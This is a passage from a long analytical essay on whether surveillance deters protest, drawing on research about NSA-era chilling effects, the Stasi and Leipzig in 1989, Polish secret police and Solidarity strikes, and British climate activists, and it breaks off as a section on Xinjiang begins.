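Much of the early evidence comes from studies of how people's online behavior changed after the June 2013 disclosures about online surveillance by the US National Security Agency. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Penney's 2016 study of Wikipedia, which found a significant fall in traffic to 48 articles on privacy-sensitive subjects after the news. The study covered more than 81 million page views. Marthews and Tucker found a similar fall in sensitive Google searches across 41 countries.

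These studies have an advantage over most later ones because they recorded what people did when they didn't know a researcher would look. But everyone heard the news at about the same time, so the studies had no randomly chosen comparison group that hadn't heard it, and interest in the subjects might have changed anyway. Some people may also have switched to other services. Rosso and colleagues found that use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, rose after the disclosures.

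Stoycheff's Facebook experiment, also published in 2016, examined what people were willing to say rather than what they read. Karpa cites it for the view that surveillance deters people from exchanging opinions online, particularly on sensitive topics. In a later experiment with 540 Americans, Stoycheff compared a notice about tracking cookies with one about content moderation. Both produced negative feelings, but only the tracking notice made people hold back. Later results have been less uniform. Stubenvoll and Binder, for example, taught Austrian students about data collection and found no significant effect on their behaviour.

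Festic and colleagues followed 827 people, representative of internet users in German-speaking Switzerland, for six weeks in autumn 2023. The participants believed that the study was about online news. Every three days, each received a notification and a short article on a sensitive subject. At each of the 19 prompts, the material had a 70 per cent chance of mentioning data tracking. For example, the ordinary article on abortion described a new ban in some US states, while the tracking version described women deleting their period-tracking apps because of the ban.

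The tracking versions lowered people's comfort with sharing an opinion on the subject by 0.17 points on a five-point scale, and also lowered their comfort with disclosing personal details. They made people less likely to feel comfortable searching for information, so that someone with a 50 per cent chance of feeling comfortable would drop to about 47 per cent. Each person was compared with themselves, so the results can't come from cautious people happening to land in one group.

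It is less clear that feeling watched caused the change. The tracking versions raised people's sense of being watched by only 0.04 on a five-point scale, much less than they lowered comfort with sharing opinions. They may have lowered comfort partly by making the subject itself seem riskier. Someone reading about women who delete an app because of an abortion ban could notice the specific legal danger without feeling more watched in general.

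The study also provides some evidence on whether self-censorship builds up. People who happened to receive more tracking articles were less comfortable searching, but they weren't clearly less comfortable sharing opinions or personal details. The lack of a clear effect on sharing is weak evidence against a build-up, because most participants received about 13 tracking articles out of 19, so their exposure varied little. For opinions, the margin of error includes both no cumulative effect and one several times larger than the immediate effect.

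Evidence from China suggests that people adapt to surveillance. In a separate study, *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (2025), Chen and Zhan used two pilot surveillance projects that coincided with national surveys. They argue that pervasive monitoring makes people follow rules more closely, but that the effect weakens as people get used to it and reassess the risk of disobeying. Bentham expected much the same of his prisoners. However, people have far more low-risk chances to test the enforcement of everyday rules than to test how the state responds to protest. They could learn that minor offences go unpunished despite the cameras and still believe that they would be caught at a demonstration.

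### Who falls silent

An average effect of three percentage points might be harmless, but the total effect of surveillance could be much larger. People in all these experiments already lived with a good deal of surveillance, so the experiments measured only the effect of a little more fear added to what they already felt. On the other hand, people lose nothing by declining to answer a survey question, and many who decline might still join a protest they cared about.

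How much a small effect matters depends on whom it silences. In Granovetter's example, 100 people have thresholds from 0 to 99, and each joins a protest once that many others have joined. If fear keeps three of them at home whatever happens, the protest stops growing at the lowest missing threshold. If the three are chosen at random, the crowd averages about 24 people instead of 100. If they come from the ten readiest to act, it averages about two, and if they come from the ten most cautious, about 92. Real crowds are less fragile than this, because several people usually share each threshold. But silencing three per cent of people can still matter very little or a great deal, and we can't tell which from a survey average.

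Interviews with activists are more directly relevant. *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe. They were opposition politicians, human rights defenders, civil society leaders and journalists who had all experienced or strongly suspected state surveillance. They overwhelmingly reported that fear of surveillance led people to censor themselves and to avoid anyone they thought the state was watching. It also eroded trust within groups, which made it harder to organise.

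Environmental activists in Britain, a much freer country, describe similar avoidance. *Surveillance, Democracy, and Protest in a Time of Climate Crisis* (Hadjimatheou, 2023) draws on interviews by several researchers. Police surrounded and photographed one activist at a protest, and an acquaintance who saw this told him she didn't want to associate with him in case they did the same to her. Another activist kept away from people at protests because the police would search anyone who approached her. Both kept protesting but were less able to recruit new people.

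This avoidance partly recreates the isolation of Bentham's prison. People outside a prison can meet, but if they avoid anyone the police seem to be watching, organisers end up isolated without being locked up. The belief that people are being watched then harms a movement even when its boldest members ignore the threat. This harm may not require a belief that surveillance is inescapable. The acquaintance in Britain apparently thought she could escape attention quite easily by staying away from her friend.

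The interviews can't show how common any of this is. Murray and colleagues chose people whom the state had probably singled out, and all of them were still helping to hold their governments to account. Anyone who had given up altogether would be missing, which could make surveillance look less effective than it is. The interviewees had also faced physical surveillance, such as men waiting outside the house, which may explain their caution as much as digital surveillance does.

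Fear doesn't always make a government's critics less active, either. Mak and colleagues, whose work Festic and colleagues summarise, surveyed 504 people in Hong Kong in two waves to study the effects of its national security law. They found no direct effect on political expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but this fear led them to manage their privacy more carefully, and they engaged more in politics. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026) describes a similar pattern among 13 activists in Kampala, most of them students, who oppose an oil pipeline. They covertly organise small protests, using several layers of precautions to limit state surveillance. Those precautions presumably make it harder to invite the strangers a small protest would need to become a large one.

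## Why did the Stasi fail to prevent the revolution of 1989?

East Germany's history is better evidence than surveys or interviews on whether the fear of being watched protects a government for decades. After Soviet troops crushed an uprising there in June 1953, the communist state went 36 years without another large protest, and its secret police, the Stasi, built one of the densest networks of informers on record. Then, in autumn 1989, the ruling Socialist Unity Party lost control of the country in about ten weeks, even though the Stasi was still fully staffed.

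### Staff, informers and opened letters

According to Gary Bruce's essay in *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (2014), the Stasi had 91,015 full-time staff and 173,000 informers when the regime collapsed, or about one in 50 East Germans between the ages of 18 and 80. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs raised the estimate of informers in 1989 from 174,000 to 189,000. In a country of about 16 million people, that is one informer for every 85. Before the war, the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, had about 7,000 employees for a population more than three times as large as East Germany's.

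Many of the informers watched nobody in particular. About 30,000 only provided a home where Stasi officers could meet their sources, and another 33,000, typically officials known to support the regime, reported on society in general terms. In Perleberg, a rural district of about 90,000 people, 24 of the 53 Stasi employees worked directly on surveillance. They held about seven meetings a day with informers and received more than 5,000 written reports in most years. The Stasi promoted officers partly on such counts, so officers had good reason to choose whoever was easiest to recruit. About half of all informers were party members. This annoyed Stasi leaders, who believed known members were badly placed to learn what other people really thought.

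The Stasi also opened about 3,000 of the 90,000 letters posted each day in Erfurt, or one in 30, according to a note in Popplewell's *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (1992). If the Stasi had chosen letters at random, someone who posted one a week would have had an 83 per cent chance of having at least one opened within a year. Patchy surveillance can therefore reach nearly everyone at some point, which helps to explain why people might overestimate it.

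The Stasi used a method it called Zersetzung, or decomposition, against known dissidents. Steinert's *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment* (2022) describes officers sending anonymous love letters to break up marriages, spreading rumours within dissident groups and making employers demote people. They also broke into flats and removed objects to make the occupants feel they were losing control of their lives. Several victims killed themselves. Zersetzung was a form of pre-emption and had almost no deterrent effect, because other people rarely saw it happening and even the victims often couldn't tell who was responsible.

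The Stasi also had informers at the centre of the opposition, so a lack of sources among the organisers does not explain its failure in autumn 1989. Wolfgang Schnur, a lawyer who defended dissidents, had worked for the Stasi since 1964. According to Jens Gieseke's *The History of the Stasi* (2014), in 1988 Schnur wept with a jailed singer and met a Stasi officer almost every night to pass on what clients had told him in confidence. He went on to chair Democratic Awakening, one of the opposition groups founded in October 1989.

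### What East Germans thought the Stasi could see

Gieseke rejects both the claim that the Stasi controlled virtually everything and the claim that it hardly mattered to ordinary people. In an essay in *The Stasi at Home and Abroad*, he calls the idea that it totally penetrated society misleading. Officers concentrated on people who wanted to leave the country, economic problems, and the loyalty of officials and managers. From 1961 onwards, 70 to 80 per cent of the people they arrested had tried to leave East Germany.

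Workers could complain about wages, prices and shortages, and even tell political jokes, and the vast majority feared no punishment for it. The Stasi classed such remarks as "politically unclear" rather than hostile. But it harshly suppressed any collective action, and by the 1970s and 1980s even small walkouts had almost disappeared. This line between individual complaint and collective action resembles the tolerance limit in Daymude and colleagues' model. People were therefore not hiding everything from one another. A man who complained at work about empty shops would have heard his colleagues complain too, but he couldn't learn from this whether any of them would join him in a street protest.

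It is hard to tell how closely East Germans felt watched. The dissident Jens Reich compared the Stasi's presence to a scratchy undershirt, and Gieseke thinks nearly everyone had to allow for opened letters, hidden microphones or informers. But when the oral historian Dorothee Wierling interviewed East Germans about their lives, many barely mentioned the Stasi. She suggests that many, especially in the working class, may never have felt affected by it. Gieseke replies that people's efforts to live inconspicuously are a sign of pressure. This is hard to test, because contented people also live inconspicuously.

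Some of what East Germans believed about the Stasi was certainly exaggerated. Bruce notes that people who refused to become informers were not harmed for it, but that East Germans didn't know this at the time. Refusing seemed dangerous, and people who had refused safely probably saw little reason to tell others, so the mistaken belief could last for decades.

In other places people knew where the Stasi's reach ended. In the 1960s somebody in the village of Dabel painted hostile slogans, including one on the wall of the local policeman's house. Stasi officers were sure that the villagers knew who had done it, but for years nobody told them, even though the village had 46 informers. East Germans generally believed that the secret police were powerful but don't seem to have thought them inescapable, so the case tests a weaker version of the first premise.

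### Informers in place of prison cells

Steinert argues that more surveillance can reduce the number of people in prison, even though it uncovers more opponents, if the regime would rather imprison innocent people than miss a real opponent. Suppose the police have 100 suspects, of whom ten are opponents, and can't tell which. The regime locks up all 100. If informers then help it identify the opponents, it may lock up only 12 people, including nine of the ten. It misses one opponent, but it has 88 fewer prisoners and far fewer angry families.

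To test this, Steinert compared East German counties between 1984 and 1988, using the Stasi's own records of informers, prisoners and people under investigation. Counties with more informers relative to their population sent fewer people to prison under political laws the following year. Counties with high levels of informers had about five fewer political imprisonments than those with low levels. Steinert controlled for the number of people each Stasi office already regarded as dissidents, because the Stasi sent more informers to restless places. Counties with more informers also used more Zersetzung, but that result disappears in some checks.

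*Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization* (Steinert and Dworschak, 2022) describes two extreme cases. In 1987 the Stasi office in Eisenhüttenstadt had 734 informers per 100,000 people, and the county had two political imprisonments. Halle-Neustadt had 101 informers per 100,000 people and 17 political imprisonments, though it was also larger.

People may have behaved more cautiously where there were more informers, so the Stasi had fewer people to arrest. Steinert doubts this, because East Germans rarely knew who the informers were, let alone how many there were locally. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, by Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), contains some evidence that people could sense how many there were. After 1992, when citizens could apply to read their own Stasi files, more people per head applied in the districts that had had more informers. But this compares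 only 15 districts, and an application made in the 1990s is weak evidence of what someone sensed in 1985.

### Damage that outlasted the state

Lichter and colleagues mainly wanted to know how the informers affected society in the long run. The Stasi didn't distribute informers at random, so simply comparing counties would be misleading. They therefore compared neighbouring counties on either side of a Stasi district border. These counties had the same laws and economic policies, because the party ran almost everything from Berlin, but they could have very different numbers of informers, because each Stasi district office chose its own methods. To exclude local reasons for recruiting, they used only the part of each county's informer density that they could predict from the rest of its district.

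They then followed East Germans who first took part in a national survey in 1990, and assigned each person to the county where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell. Informers who actively spied made up 0.38 per cent of a county's population on average. The table shows the estimated effect of raising that share by 0.14 percentage points, or one standard deviation (a typical difference between counties).

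| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Interest in politics | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Political engagement | 0.18 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Monthly income | €84 lower |

The finding that informers reduced trust depends heavily on the method. In the raw data, people from counties with more informers trusted strangers slightly more. The relationship becomes clearly negative only when the analysis compares neighbouring counties and accounts for local differences, possibly because the Stasi sent informers to places where people were already more sociable. Anyone who doubts the comparison of neighbouring counties has little reason to accept the finding.

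The survey had no question about trust until 2003. Interest and engagement in politics were already lower in the early 1990s, so the Stasi had probably done this damage before 1989. Almost every county in East Germany still had large protests that autumn, including those with the most informers, even though withdrawn and suspicious people ought to be harder to organise.

### Leipzig, week by week

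The demonstrations grew out of Monday prayers for peace at St Nicholas' Church in Leipzig. On 4 September 1989 about 1,200 people gathered there, some with banners calling for an open country, and Stasi agents tore the banners down, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* A week later the Stasi arrested many of the demonstrators. The courts sent activists to prison for several months, but this set off acts of solidarity across the country.

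On 25 September, police lines blocked the roads from the church to the market. The crowd turned the other way, met people who had been waiting in the side streets, and marched along the city's ring road for the first time. Museum in der Runden Ecke's *September 25, 1989* puts the number of marchers at about 5,000 and describes the police as evidently surprised. The police did nothing to stop the march. Like Bentham's experimenting prisoners, several thousand people had now got away with an offence, though theirs was large and public. About 20,000 people came on 2 October, according to *WE are the People!*.

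Many people expected bloodshed on 9 October. The Chinese army had killed protesters in Beijing four months earlier, and thousands of police, soldiers and party militia were waiting in Leipzig. About 70,000 people marched anyway. Six well-known local figures, including the conductor Kurt Masur and three party officials, issued an appeal for calm over the city's loudspeakers. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief in Leipzig, ordered the forces to hold back unless demonstrators attacked them. Egon Krenz, the member of the party leadership responsible for security, did not telephone from Berlin to approve the decision until most of the march had passed.

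Krenz later maintained that he had never wanted to use force. Popplewell notes that Stasi officers who felt Krenz had betrayed them had their own reasons to tell the story differently, so it is unclear how close the leadership came to ordering force. The size of the crowd must have mattered, because officials who might have dispersed 5,000 people with truncheons would probably have needed guns to stop 70,000, and nobody in Berlin had clearly told them to shoot.

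European History Online's *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig, 1989* reports that 120,000 people demonstrated on 16 October. Erich Honecker, the party leader, resigned two days later, and on 23 October the crowd reached about 320,000. The Stasi kept counting the protests, and its records list almost 400 demonstrations around the country between mid-October and November, with more than two million participants. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

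### Conformity, blinkers and prisoners

Pfaff uses East Germany to argue against Foucault. In Pfaff's account, people adapted to the Stasi by performing loyalty at work and on public occasions, and increasing numbers privately broke with the regime. They put their energy into friends, family and hobbies, where the state saw much less. Such a system can secure compliance as long as its power seems unassailable. Once its authority is in doubt, people can revolt suddenly, and the revolt reflects their actual views better than their years of obedience did.

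This fits the speed of events in Leipzig, where the crowd grew fourfold in one week and more than threefold in the next, as one would expect if people were waiting for enough others to join. But it doesn't explain why authority came into doubt in 1989 rather than 1979, or why the Stasi, despite its thousands of reports on the public mood, gave the party so little useful warning.

Popplewell argues that the Stasi knew a great deal but misunderstood it. In June 1989 its central evaluation staff could list the leading opposition figures by name, and officers had been reporting shortages for years. But each level of the organisation condensed the reports before passing them up, and a former member of the central staff complained that the original information no longer reached Berlin. The Stasi also shared the party's ideology, which attributed discontent to enemies or poor explanation. Even during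 the revolution, the Stasi believed that presenting party policies more vigorously would put things right. Popplewell concludes that the Stasi's distorted picture of society strengthened the party's opposition to reform.

Some of this evidence comes from former officers who, in 1990, had strong reason to blame their superiors, but the Stasi's own papers from the summer and autumn of 1989 show the same habits of thought. Accurate reports might have prompted earlier concessions or an earlier crackdown, though no one can know whether either would have saved the regime. Popplewell's account does show that a secret police force can collect enough information and still use it badly.

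Steinert and Dworschak add that the regime's visible punishments may have worked against it. For 69 counties with complete data, they counted the days from 4 September to the county's first protest. Each additional political prisoner from 1985 to 1988 raised the chance of a first protest at any given moment by about 2.5 per cent. If the effect compounds, as their model assumes, a county with 60 such prisoners was about 3.5 times as likely to start protesting at any given moment as one with nine, which in practice meant starting about a week earlier.

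Steinert and Dworschak make the same comparison for Zersetzung and find no effect, or a slight delay. This supports their explanation, because the neighbours of a political prisoner knew whom to blame, while the victims of Zersetzung often didn't. The prisoners themselves probably played a smaller part, because many were still in prison in 1989 or had already gone to West Germany, whose government had bought the freedom of at least 33,000. Steinert and Dworschak's seven interviews with former prisoners suggest that the anger of families and colleagues mattered more, some of whom had visited the prisons and seen what the inmates looked like.

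The study controls for population and for the number of dissidents the Stasi had identified, but restless counties could still have had both more prisoners and earlier protests for reasons missing from the Stasi's files. Since nearly every county eventually joined the protests, the finding concerns the order in which they did so. Together with Steinert's other study, it suggests that informers may have delayed the protests by letting the regime imprison fewer people, but a delay of a week or so was not enough to prevent the revolution.

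### Moscow, Hungary and the economy

The East German regime had never depended on surveillance alone. After the 1953 uprising the Soviet army stayed in the country, and from 1961 the Wall kept most discontented people from leaving. Honecker also tried to win people over with social benefits. Nobody can say how much of the long calm before 1989 came from fear of the Stasi and how much from the expectation that Soviet tanks would put down another uprising.

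Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that the Soviet Union would no longer intervene in the affairs of its allies. Steinert and Dworschak call this a key enabling factor, and the comparison with 1953 supports them. The Stasi was far smaller in 1953, yet the regime survived because it had the backing of Soviet troops. In 1989 the regime had an enormous secret police but no promise of outside help. Still, Gorbachev's policy can't be the whole explanation, because East Germany had its own army and police, and the Chinese leadership had just shown that a communist party could crush a mass movement without foreign troops.

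Hungary helps explain the revolution's timing. On 11 September 1989 its government let East Germans cross freely into Austria, and tens of thousands left for the West. For nearly three decades most of the Stasi's arrests had been for attempts to leave, and now anyone who could reach Hungary could go. An open border can weaken protest by drawing away the people most likely to take part, but this one also showed everyone who stayed that the state could no longer enforce its most important prohibition.

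Economic decline explains less well why the revolution came in 1989. Stagnation, poor supplies and pollution fed discontent throughout the 1980s, and without them fewer people would have wanted to march. But these problems had frustrated people for years without leading to a sizeable demonstration.

The marchers in Leipzig had begun to doubt that anyone would punish them, though none of these causes had made them harder to see. They walked past the police on the ring road, and many presumably assumed that informers were walking beside them. In the model of Daymude and colleagues, the person in the first example gains 1 by speaking out and stays at home when a punishment of 1.2 is certain. If surveillance is still complete but the authorities seem only half as likely to punish what they see, the expected punishment falls to 0.6, and the same person marches.

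Belief in the Stasi's reach had helped keep order for decades. In 1989 it stopped deterring people, even though the Stasi still had its staff, informers and files. Later that year, as officers hurried to destroy their records, protesters began to occupy the Stasi's offices.

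## Can surveillance provoke protest?

In East Germany, protests began slightly earlier in counties that had sent more people to prison for political offences, but covert harassment had no such effect. Surveillance might also provoke people directly. Hager and Krakowski (2024) argue in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* that it did in communist Poland, where places with more secret police officers also had more strikes. If they are right, feeling watched can make some people more willing to resist, which is the opposite of what the strong claim assumes.

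### Officers, strikes and Saturday work

Hager and Krakowski studied Upper Silesia, an industrial region in southern Poland, using declassified lists of secret police officers from 1945 to 1989. Of the region's 297 municipalities, 49 had at least one officer at some point. To measure protest, the researchers counted 276 strikes by Solidarity between 1980 and 1986. Solidarity was an independent trade union that formed in 1980 and grew into a mass movement against communist rule. At first, strikers mostly wanted better pay and safer work, but their demands became more political, especially after the government imposed martial law in December 1981.

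The study also measures quieter resistance. The regime expected people to do supposedly voluntary work on some Saturdays, and many signed the attendance list and then did nothing. Officials recorded the value of this work from 1975 to 1979, and Hager and Krakowski treat a low value per head as a sign of sabotage.

Each additional officer was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest and 0.07 standard deviations less sabotage. The increase in protest amounts to roughly one extra strike per officer every twelve years, but the most heavily policed municipality had 116 officers at its peak. This pattern is surprising because one might expect repression to push people from open protest into covert resistance.

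Hager and Krakowski suggest that protest organisers discouraged sabotage to avoid giving the authorities an excuse for violence. Solidarity did discipline its members, and its strike guards protected machinery from theft and damage. But the sabotage figures end in 1979, the year before Solidarity formed. The organisers of earlier protests may have behaved in the same way. Another possible explanation is that people shirked less when the secret police were nearby. Hager and Krakowski doubt this, partly because sabotage was also lower where officers had no instructions to look for it, but workers would hardly have known what an officer's instructions were.

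### Anger and proof of loyalty

To find out why surveillance might lead to protest, Hager and Krakowski conducted 20 interviews and analysed 62 testimonies by dissidents. In the testimonies, anger was the emotion most closely associated with surveillance. Zdzisław Mnich, a trade union leader in Bielsko-Biała, was furious to discover that the police had been searching his belongings. They had been watching him for more than a decade, and he concluded that they would go on watching him however he behaved. He responded by distributing leaflets against the regime. Mnich's conclusion was close to a belief that surveillance is inescapable, but it gave him one less reason to be cautious.

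The other mechanism depends on informers. When anyone might be an informer, people who keep quiet can look suspicious to their friends. In 1977 Kazimierz Świtoń joined a Catholic society in Katowice without knowing that it included an opposition group. The members suspected him of working for the police and asked him to take part in a public hunger strike. They accepted him after he agreed.

In the model of Daymude and colleagues, people lose nothing by staying silent, so adding this pressure changes the calculation. The person in the earlier example stays silent because speaking out, with punishment certain, would leave them 0.2 worse off. If silence would lose them friends whose trust is worth 0.3, speaking out becomes the better choice, even though they are still certain the police will see and punish them.

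The pressure probably works only on people who want the trust of the regime's opponents, and they may be able to earn it without protesting. When the science fiction writer Stanisław Lem faced rumours that he was an agent, he showed his defiance in 1953 by going on holiday with friends instead of mourning Stalin. Public defiance also isn't reliable proof that someone isn't an informer. Wolfgang Schnur, who chaired an East German opposition group, was a Stasi informer.

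Openness can also make informers less useful, because they have little to add once organisers have announced who they are. Jan Jurkiewicz, a student leader in Katowice, recalled thinking that the police would find it hard to conspire against students who put their own names on notice boards. In briefings from the time, the secret police acknowledged that informers at the university had become less important and were submitting far fewer reports. But openness offers no protection against a government willing to arrest everyone named.

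### Did the officers cause the strikes?

Industrial towns may have had more strikes and more officers without one causing the other. The government had good reason to guard mines and steelworks, and trade unions are likely to be strongest where many people work together. Hager and Krakowski try to rule this out in several ways. The table shows the estimated change, in standard deviations, associated with one more officer.

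| Comparison | Protest | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| All municipalities, no adjustments | +0.09 | −0.07 |
| Each municipality with itself over time | +0.16 | not available |
| Municipalities, allowing for population, industry and earlier unrest | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| Using the location of spying priests, as first published | +0.15 | −0.13 |
| The same, after correction | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.17 |

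Comparing a municipality with itself over time removes lasting differences, such as whether it has a coal mine. However, the government may have sent officers in response to strikes. The number of secret police agents per head in Upper Silesia more than doubled between 1980 and 1984, and the government had an obvious reason to send them where it faced the most trouble. The association remains after allowing for strikes in the previous year or two, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

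Hager and Krakowski also controlled for municipalities' population, wealth, coal deposits, active mines, and unrest in the 1940s, among other factors. The association with protest shrank by about half but remained significant. They measured industry by the presence of minerals such as zinc and lead, which is a rough guide because a large factory needn't stand on a mineral deposit. They also paired municipalities that had officers with their nearest neighbours that had none, and again found more protest in those with officers. But an industrial town's nearest neighbour without officers may well be a farming village.

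Their most ambitious argument for causation relies on priests. From 1949 to 1956 the secret police ran a programme to recruit Catholic priests as spies, often by blackmail. For example, they threatened Emanuel Grim with possibly false evidence that he had a secret lover and a child. Spying priests helped the police recruit other informers, sometimes by passing on what parishioners had told them in confession. The Church strongly opposed the programme, and it decided where each priest served, usually to fill a vacancy.

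Suppose one of two similar towns happens to get a priest with a drinking problem. The police blackmail him, build a network around him, and thirty years later still have more officers there than in the other town. If the priest's town also has more strikes, surveillance is probably the cause. This reasoning works only if the police were no more likely to recruit priests in restless towns than in calm ones, and the priest affected later strikes only by helping the police expand.

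Hager and Krakowski published the study in 2021 and corrected it in 2024. Their method first uses the priests to predict how many officers each place had, then tests whether places with higher predictions had more strikes. The original version allowed for population, industry and the other differences only in the first step. When they allowed for these in both steps, the estimated effect on protest fell from 0.154 to 0.038 and was no longer statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a small reduction in protest to an increase almost as large as the original estimate. The estimated effect on sabotage grew stronger. Hager and Krakowski point out that the sample was small and that this was only one of several pieces of evidence, but the other pieces are the comparisons that the priests were supposed to back up.

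The priests also predicted officer numbers less well than they had seemed to. *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (2023) re-ran more than 60 studies that used this kind of method. For the Polish study, the standard measure of how well the priests predict officer numbers fell from 109 to about 3, below the usual minimum of 10, when the calculation allowed for unequal variation between places. A test designed for weak predictors still favoured some increase in protest, but it put no upper limit on the size of the increase and did not adjust for population or industry.

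The places where the police recruited priests were also probably not effectively random. Nalepa and Pop-Eleches (2019), in *Authoritarian Institutional Infiltration*, found that the police had more success in areas where huge numbers of people had moved after the war, because local institutions there were weak and parishioners hardly knew one another. Those areas may also have differed in their readiness to strike, although Hager and Krakowski accounted for the mix of migrants in each place. The published version, *Authoritarian Infiltration of Organizations* (2022), concludes that infiltration made the Church less able to shape the political attitudes of frequent churchgoers. If so, the recruited priests could have reduced protest directly, which would lead Hager and Krakowski to underestimate any increase in protest caused by surveillance.

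### What people in Upper Silesia believed

The study uses officer counts to measure part of the regime's capability, but it doesn't measure what people in each municipality believed about surveillance. Poles could learn about it from rumours and police mistakes. In one case, officers who meant to bug a professor's flat in Wrocław broke into a neighbour's instead. Even Edward Gierek, the party leader, suspected that someone was spying on him. But if people everywhere felt watched, that feeling can't explain why some towns had more strikes than others. If the feeling was stronger where there were more officers, it might explain the difference, but so might anything else the officers did, such as questioning people or searching their homes.

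The argument about priests is in tension with the proposed mechanisms. It depends on the priests' spying having stayed secret, because parishioners who discovered it might have turned against the regime for that reason alone. The mechanisms work only if people knew they were being watched. Both can be true if the priests kept their secret in the 1950s and the officers of the 1980s did not. Nalepa and Pop-Eleches think that most of the infiltration went undetected, but the recruited priests had a public organisation with its own periodicals, and the Pope excommunicated two of its leaders.

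The testimonies can't show what most people felt, because they come from dissidents, and people too frightened to join the opposition would not be among them. Even so, some of the testimonies describe fear. Friends of one union member, Janusz Wiśniewski, said that after his first encounters with the secret police he was paralysed by fear and gave up union work completely. Another activist, Barbara Kozłowska, remembered that many people were too afraid to read underground newspapers, but also that angry students took the legs off chairs to use as weapons if they had to fight the police.

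Thomson (2024) offers a rival explanation of Polish protest. After Stalin's death in 1953, divided party leaders could no longer control their secret police effectively, and the smaller force that emerged had too few agents and informants to monitor and repress the opposition. Poland had about two secret police agents per 1,000 people in 1984, while East Germany had nearly six full-time Stasi staff and about twelve informers per 1,000 people in 1989. This explanation and Hager and Krakowski's could both be right. A few officers in a town might be enough to anger people but too few to find and stop the organisers, in which case a much larger force might have reduced protest.

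### Anger and fear among climate activists

More recent evidence comes from Britain, where the police and courts have become tougher on disruptive climate protests. *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions* (Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,375 subscribers to the mailing list of the protest group Extinction Rebellion UK in the winter of 2024–25. About 34 per cent said they had been under surveillance, 13 per cent said they had been arrested and 1 per cent said they had been to jail.

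People who expected more repression felt more anger, more contempt for the authorities and more fear. Anger and contempt went with a greater willingness to take part in disruptive action, such as blocking roads, while fear went with less willingness. These effects almost cancelled out. Multiplying the links in the statistical model gives a net increase in willingness of less than 0.03 standard deviations for each standard deviation of expected repression. For lawful action, such as approved marches and petitions, only anger was linked to willingness to take part.

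People who had already experienced repression were clearly more willing to take disruptive action and slightly less afraid. Their willingness was about 0.3 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of past repression. But this may be because people who take disruptive action, such as blocking roads, are more likely both to be arrested and to plan more of it. Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues controlled for how often people had taken part in past events, which doesn't measure how disruptive they had been. The study also groups surveillance with arrests, fines and jail, so it can't show the effect of surveillance alone.

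The respondents were also unusually committed. Their median age was 63, many were retired, and fewer than 1 per cent of the 160,103 people invited are in the final sample. It did not include anyone who had left the mailing list out of fear. As in the rest of the sample, younger respondents who had experienced more repression were more willing to take disruptive action, but they were less willing to join lawful protests. Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues suggest that they may have had careers to lose or have stopped trusting official channels.

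Experiments avoid the problem of whether repression or activism came first. In *A fight against all odds*, researchers showed 443 people in Britain invented news articles to change how risky protest seemed. The articles changed people's sense of the risk but had no direct effect on their willingness to join lawful or disruptive climate protests. The risk affected willingness only indirectly, through other motives. This fits the survey, where expected repression pushed people both toward and away from protest. Neither study shows what happens where protesters face torture or decades in prison. As *Resistance in repressive contexts* notes, almost all such research comes from democracies, where activism is relatively safe.

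### Without a neighbour to suspect

In Broadstreet's *Does Surveillance Work?*, Hager and Krakowski argue that digital surveillance is less likely than informers to provoke resistance, because a camera gives people no reason to suspect their friends. People who aren't suspected of informing don't need to prove their loyalty by, for example, going on hunger strike. Hager and Krakowski also expect digital surveillance to cause less anger, because people see less of the enemy. This fits Xu's experiment with Chinese students, in which digital surveillance reduced their approval of the university less than informers did.

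The argument that digital surveillance provokes less anger is less certain than the argument about loyalty. Hager and Krakowski also suggested that people could escape digital surveillance by staying offline, which would make it less oppressive than the Polish kind. But staying offline doesn't protect people from street cameras that recognise faces. Machines can also collect far more of the private detail that Polish dissidents found humiliating. People may become angry if they discover this, though they may never discover it or may have nobody in particular to blame.

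Governments often use machines and informers together. All the Ugandan activists interviewed for *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* assumed they were under extensive surveillance. One had changed phones three times after hearing strange noises on the line. When neighbours saw another activist's arrest on television, the activist told them it was someone else, in case they were spies. When the police learn of a plan, activists like these can't easily tell whether someone has betrayed them or the police have tapped a phone. The possibility of a tapped phone could protect an innocent member from suspicion and so weaken the pressure to prove loyalty, even where there are informers.

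The Ugandans keep protesting, usually in groups of about 20, but they respond to suspicion by hiding more. Some don't even tell fellow activists where they live, and some give the police false phone numbers or addresses when arrested. The Katowice students, by contrast, published their names. The punishment each group was likely to face may explain much of the difference. Several of the Ugandan activists mentioned Stephen Kwikiriza, an environmental campaigner whom plain-clothes officers abducted in June 2024, tortured and held for six days.

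## What does Xinjiang show about surveillance backed by mass detention?

The Chinese government has detained perhaps a tenth of the Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang. People there have hundreds of thousands of examples to think about, compared with the one abducted campaigner the Ugandan activists had in mind. The region also has some of the most intensive surveillance anywhere, and outsiders know of almost no organised Uyghur protest there since 2017. If the strong claim is true anywhere, it should be true in Xinjiang. But detention on that scale might have stopped protest even if nobody had believed the surveillance was inescapable.

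About 12 million Uyghurs live in Xinjiang, alongside Kazakhs, other Turkic Muslims and many Han Chinese, China's majority group. The government began a "strike hard" campaign against terrorism there in 2014. Human Rights Watch (2026) dates its sharp escalation to August 2016, when Chen Quanguo, who had run Tibet, became the region's Communist Party secretary.

### From a flag to a camp

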